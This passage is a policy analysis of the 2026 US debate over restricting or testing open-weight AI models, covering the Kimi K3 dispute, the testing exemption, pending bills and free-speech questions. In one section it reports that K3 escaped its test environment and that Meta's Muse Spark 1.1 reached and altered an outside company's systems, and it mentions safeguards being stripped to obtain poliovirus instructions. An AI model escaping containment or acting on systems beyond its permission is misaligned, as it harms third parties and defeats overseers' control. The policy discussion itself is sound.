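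The government has also been slower to carry out the Action Plan's protective measures than its challenges to state laws. The plan called for stronger screening of synthetic DNA orders, a safeguard that does not restrict open models. The Wilson Center's audit found no new government-wide framework with the enforcement the plan requested, though some of the work may not be public.

The review may also miss rules that hold back open models because of who responds to it. The companies with the most to gain from repeal have staff to write letters, but a large closed developer has no reason to report a rule that mainly hurts its open competitors, and a volunteer who maintains a fine-tuned model may never hear about the review. In California, the committee listed six organisations that had taken a position on SB 1000, and none appears to be a model host or a group for open developers. TechNet,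 an industry association, objected that the bill made developers police downstream users. Disability Rights California raised the problem with synthetic voices, and the final law included a temporary exemption. No one seems to have raised the problem of a file of weights without a user interface.

These are good reasons to run a review differently, but they don't justify leaving old rules alone. The EU seems to have adopted its duties for general-purpose models without an official estimate of their cost, and California removed its user threshold without one. If officials never review old rules, errors like these stay in place, and so do rules that have become too weak. A review can find both problems if the agency asks about both. The agency could require an estimate of the harm a rule prevents before proposing repeal, seek evidence from fraud investigators and victims' groups, and ask the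 maintainers of widely used open models directly instead of waiting for them to write in.

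## The 2026 US dispute over banning or testing open models

Some administration officials were considering new rules to restrict open models while the administration was still looking for existing rules that hold them back. The dispute followed Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026. By early August, the White House had imposed no ban and had left open models out of its new safety testing.

### From Kimi K3 to the August exemption

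Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and of distilling American models, according to the Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that some officials wanted to retaliate with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. The press also reported that officials might bar American companies from using these models.

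More than 70 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a public letter supporting open models. The signatories argued that open weights give more people access to AI, strengthen competition and leave customers in control of their own systems. They wanted the government to deal with distillation through targeted legal and commercial measures.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied in a post for the company. He denied that it had ever wanted a ban, and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, possibly in secret and for its army alone. He also feared that people would use powerful models for hacking or biological attacks. He argued that a ban on American companies would reduce neither danger, because attackers are rarely legitimate American businesses.

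Amodei asked for tighter limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

The White House was already preparing a voluntary programme. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers could give the government access to their leading models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order ruled out compulsory licensing. On 4 August, officials told American companies in a private meeting that open models would be exempt.

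Reports of that meeting differ on which open models the plan would exempt. A Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times said the exemption covered open models from Chinese rivals. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported for POLITICO that it covered open models in general and that the programme would focus on American developers' top products. MacCarthy understood it to include American open models such as those from Meta and Reflection AI. The exemption probably covers all open models, since the Bloomberg story also describes it in general terms. But both news reports relied on unnamed sources, and the White House had not published the framework.

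Because the programme is voluntary, exempting Chinese models changed little, as Moonshot was unlikely to offer an unreleased model to the US government. Exempting American developers matters more because they might well have taken part. Officials may now not see a strong American open model before its public release.

### Who gains from each position

A ban on open models would have cost Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta money. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Microsoft rents them computers. Meta publishes open models and uses them to compete with companies that charge for access.

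OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to cheap open models. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies. He believes many of the safety concerns are genuine, but notes that these companies lack "huge moats". The article also reports that OpenAI now backs tighter limits on China's access to AI chips.

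Amodei's position goes partly against Anthropic's interest, since a ban would have removed some of its cheapest competitors. But chip limits and action against distillation would hurt the same competitors, and compulsory testing would burden Anthropic less than it would burden a newcomer, because government testers already examine Anthropic's models.

The administration had its own reasons for avoiding a fight, including that President Trump was due to host Xi Jinping in Washington less than two months after the meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed an independent regulator that would give AI companies a significant say in safety reviews. If companies that sell closed models held most of the regulator's seats, its tests would probably suit closed models best.

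These interests are a reason to check each side's claims against evidence from people with less at stake. The UK and US testers found that K3 was a real advance for open models in hacking, which the letter's signatories had reason to play down. They also found it far behind the best closed models, which weakens the case for an emergency ban.

### Four options compared

How much harm openness adds depends on the threat, and the evidence of added harm is stronger for hacking than for biology. A hidden fault in a Chinese model would instead hurt the honest companies that use the model. The table applies the other four questions to the options available in 2026.

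| | Ban on American firms using Chinese open models | Testing closed models only | Testing all capable models | No testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | Some hidden faults, almost no misuse | Early warning about open models, but no direct effect on them | Some misuse and accidents, if officials can stop a release | None |
| Benefits lost | Roughly $0.6 billion to $2.2 billion a year | None from open models | A delay of some weeks for the strongest models | None |
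| Who pays | Companies that use the models | Closed developers and the government | The strongest developers and the government | Victims of harm that a test would have caught |
| What stays reversible | The ban, though users may have rebuilt their systems | Closed releases | The decision to publish, until the test is over | Closed releases |

A ban on use would also be a poor punishment for distillation. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer, so forbidding them to use Chinese models would take no money from those developers. The developers would lose some influence and perhaps some future customers.

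Testing only closed models would give officials the early warning that the NTIA wanted, but not the thresholds and prepared responses that would let them act before an open model catches up. Exempting open models could also encourage a developer with a borderline model to publish its weights, though avoiding a voluntary 30-day review is a small incentive to give a model away.

Having no testing protects the commons best in the short run. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended a light approach by saying that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after officials finished writing it. His objection is fair for detailed technical rules but weaker for testing, because testers can change their tests. They also published their first results on K3 only a week after Moonshot launched it.

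The cost of testing all capable models depends mostly on how many models the rule covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten open models a year are capable enough to require testing, that each test costs $3 million, and that a month's wait costs each model's users $5 million. The rule would cost $80 million a year. In the first section's example, openness accounts for $500 million a year of expected harm, so testing would have to prevent 16% of that harm to break even. If half of the harm came from models whose developers ignored the rule, testing would have to prevent 32% of the rest.

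Officials can reduce the burden further by testing an open model while its developer offers it only as a hosted service. The UK and US tested K3 this way, and it adds no delay if the developer already planned to wait before releasing the weights. Testers learn less, though, because they can't retrain the model as an attacker would. Amodei's proposal would solve that problem for developers subject to American law by requiring access before release.

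### Whom a ban would stop

MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, opposes banning open models as a category but wants the government to include them in its reviews. He argues that ordinary use of open models carries the same foreseeable risks as use of closed ones. Security researchers say K3 escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. During a test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached an outside company's systems and altered them. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing it less strictly.

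This is his best argument, because it does not depend on criminals misusing the models. A company that runs an open model as an agent does not want to remove its safeguards, and the model's faults would harm the company just as the same faults in a closed model would harm a customer. Tests can find such faults in both kinds of model.

The common objection to testing is that users can remove a model's safeguards after it is tested. MacCarthy describes an experiment by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open model without safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation. That is only partly true, because a closed developer can refuse a suspicious fine-tuning job or close the customer's account. A better answer is to test the version an attacker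 would use, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

MacCarthy also accepts that testing means little unless the government can ban a model that fails. The reporter Tony Peng, whom he quotes, objects that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while criminals abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy compares this with the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. He adds that people need somewhere to get the weights and somewhere to run them, usually a site such as Hugging Face or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. US law applies to all of these companies.

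The gun comparison is weak because copying a file is free, while each gun has to be made and moved. Laws against sharing pirated films or abuse images, which MacCarthy also mentions, are a closer match. These laws keep the files off ordinary websites, though they have not eliminated them.

A ban's effect would depend on the size of the model and the skill of the user. An order to American cloud companies would hinder people who want to run the largest models, but not those who run small ones on their own laptops. Removing the weights from Hugging Face would deter casual users, but Alibaba runs its own model-sharing site, ModelScope, which an American order would not reach. A ban would barely hinder a foreign intelligence service.

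How much it matters that only honest people obey a ban also depends on the harm the ban is meant to prevent. If the danger is misuse, a ban that binds only honest companies has nearly all of the drawbacks and little benefit. If the danger is a fault hidden in the model, honest companies are the potential victims, and the ban protects them because they obey it. Peng's objection therefore does not defeat a narrow rule for government systems. Representative Josh Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October, would bar Chinese open models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them.

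MacCarthy and Amodei both want to cooperate with China to deal with developers and hosts outside American law. Amodei thinks cooperation is possible at least on biological weapons, since an epidemic would threaten China too. MacCarthy would require any model sold in the United States to pass US tests, which he thinks would give Washington more leverage in talks. That leverage is smaller for open models, because American hosts can offer the weights even if the Chinese developer sells nothing in the United States. China's draft ban on exporting AI that is very good at hacking is a better sign that cooperation is possible.

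### How the bills treat weights that nobody can recall

Three bills to regulate the strongest models were before Congress or in draft by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Gottheimer and a Republican colleague introduced a fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, in November. For open models, the most important difference between the bills is what they require before release.

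| Bill | Before release | Who examines the model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer publishes a report, on release day at the latest | The developer, with licensed outside assessors for the largest companies |
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | The model must meet government standards | Government evaluators working inside the company |
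| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) has 30 days to review, and can take 30 more | The NSA |

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, counts "releasing a model weight" among the changes to a model that can require a new risk assessment. A company that released the weights of a model it had previously sold as a service could therefore have to reassess the risk, which is a sensible rule.

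The bill would not have covered K3, however. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and no released Chinese model had been trained with that many by October. The new regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it. The strictest duties, including regular reviews by outside assessors, apply only to developers with at least $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of AI spending over three years, so they would affect few developers other than the largest.

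Those assessors would find a developer's precautions acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of both. This test is close to the net-benefit formula, but it weighs the whole model and not the decision to publish it. Suppose a closed model brings $10 billion of benefits and $1 billion of expected harm, and publishing the weights would raise those figures to $11 billion and $4 billion. The open model passes, even though publishing it adds $3 billion of harm for $1 billion of benefits. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring assessors to compare open release with closed release.

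The bill's emergency powers also have a gap for open models. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days, then for renewable 90-day periods, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An order issued before publication would keep the weights private, but a later one would bind only the developer, who would no longer control the copies. The summary also describes these orders as the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. That might prevent an agency from turning to the hosting sites and cloud companies that MacCarthy's plan depends on.

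Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The bill's approval requirement is well timed for open weights, because officials would decide while the developer still held the only copy. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would effectively write the administration's current approach into law. That approach leaves out open models, so the bill's effect on them depends heavily on which models it covers.

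Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The later draft would also have government evaluators test models before release. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three bills but object that most of it would take 18 months to start. Open models could catch up with today's best closed ones in half that time or less. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Developers who publish weights could therefore be liable for agents that strangers have modified and run.

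The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would also revive a shutdown duty like the one in early versions of California's SB 1047, requiring companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The revenue test would exempt most open models, whose developers earn little from them. A hosted version that earned enough could still be covered, but its developer could shut down only its own service, not other people's copies.

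Safety advocates criticised Anthropic's draft bill, which POLITICO published in October after a leak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it might even make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model. That flaw would do the most damage with open models, because officials cannot stop one after its release. On 30 November Amodei set out a stronger plan that includes independent safety testing and government authority to block models that testers find unsafe (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

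Supporters of open models have put forward fewer plans of their own. In October the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposed a legal "safe harbor" for open weights, in response to Chinese dominance. Safe harbors normally protect people from liability if they have taken specified steps. Such a law could ease the main worry that open developers had about SB 1047, but how much it improved safety would depend on the steps it required. If they included testing a version retrained for misuse, the safe harbor would reward developers for a test that few of them run now.

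### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

Some commenters had told the NTIA that the First Amendment might protect the publication of model weights. If it does, a law requiring approval for open releases would be a prior restraint, which is a requirement to get official permission before publishing. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, so licensing would be the hardest policy to defend. Requiring approval for a hosted service looks more like ordinary business regulation.

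American courts have considered similar questions about software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court panel ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that code is speech, but allowed the restriction because it targeted what the program did.

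The Supreme Court has not decided whether model weights are speech. The argument against protecting them is that people write source code for others to read, while nobody writes weights or can read ideas in billions of numbers. The argument for protecting them is that researchers publish weights, like data, so that colleagues can examine and build on their results. A court could reasonably follow *Corley*, treating the publication of weights as partly speech and letting the government regulate their dangerous uses.

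Under that approach, the government would have to show that its rule served an important interest and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. Evidence of marginal risk would then matter in court as well as in a cost-benefit analysis. Officials could far more easily defend delaying one model that had failed a hacking test than banning all open models above a certain size. The general evidence behind the 2025 export rule would be a weak basis for either.

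The design of a licensing rule also affects whether it would survive in court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and go promptly to court to stop a film. The American AI Security Act partly meets these requirements because a developer could release its model if the NSA missed its deadline. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary bears the burden of proof and orders expire, but the developer has to bring the challenge. A system that let officials hold a model indefinitely while they decided would be the easiest to overturn.

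An order to remove a model's weights from a website would raise more free-speech problems than a ban on American companies using the model, because the ban regulates what businesses do. Moonshot could not claim First Amendment rights for what it does in Beijing, but Hugging Face and its American users could claim their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad.

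Voluntary testing mostly avoids these questions, which may be part of its appeal to the White House. MacCarthy considers the programme voluntary in name only, because companies that do not cooperate face the threat of export controls. If officials used that threat to delay the publication of weights, a developer could argue that the government had imposed a prior restraint without passing a law.

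### Outside auditors and the next Congress

In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. It relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors, as Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December.

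It is unclear whether this deadline applies to companies that publish weights. If it applies to companies rather than models, Meta would need an auditor even if its open models stayed exempt from government testing. An auditor would be a larger expense for smaller American developers such as Reflection AI. Chinese developers are not among the signatories that AP names, and the US government would have trouble making them hire an auditor.

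An audit would suit open models well if it took place before release. An annual audit could come months after the weights were public, when its findings could only be used to improve the next model.

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but Trump favours "self-policing" by the industry and could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so if every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer in its current form. Trump could also change the exemption for open models without Congress, because it rests on a framework his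 officials wrote.
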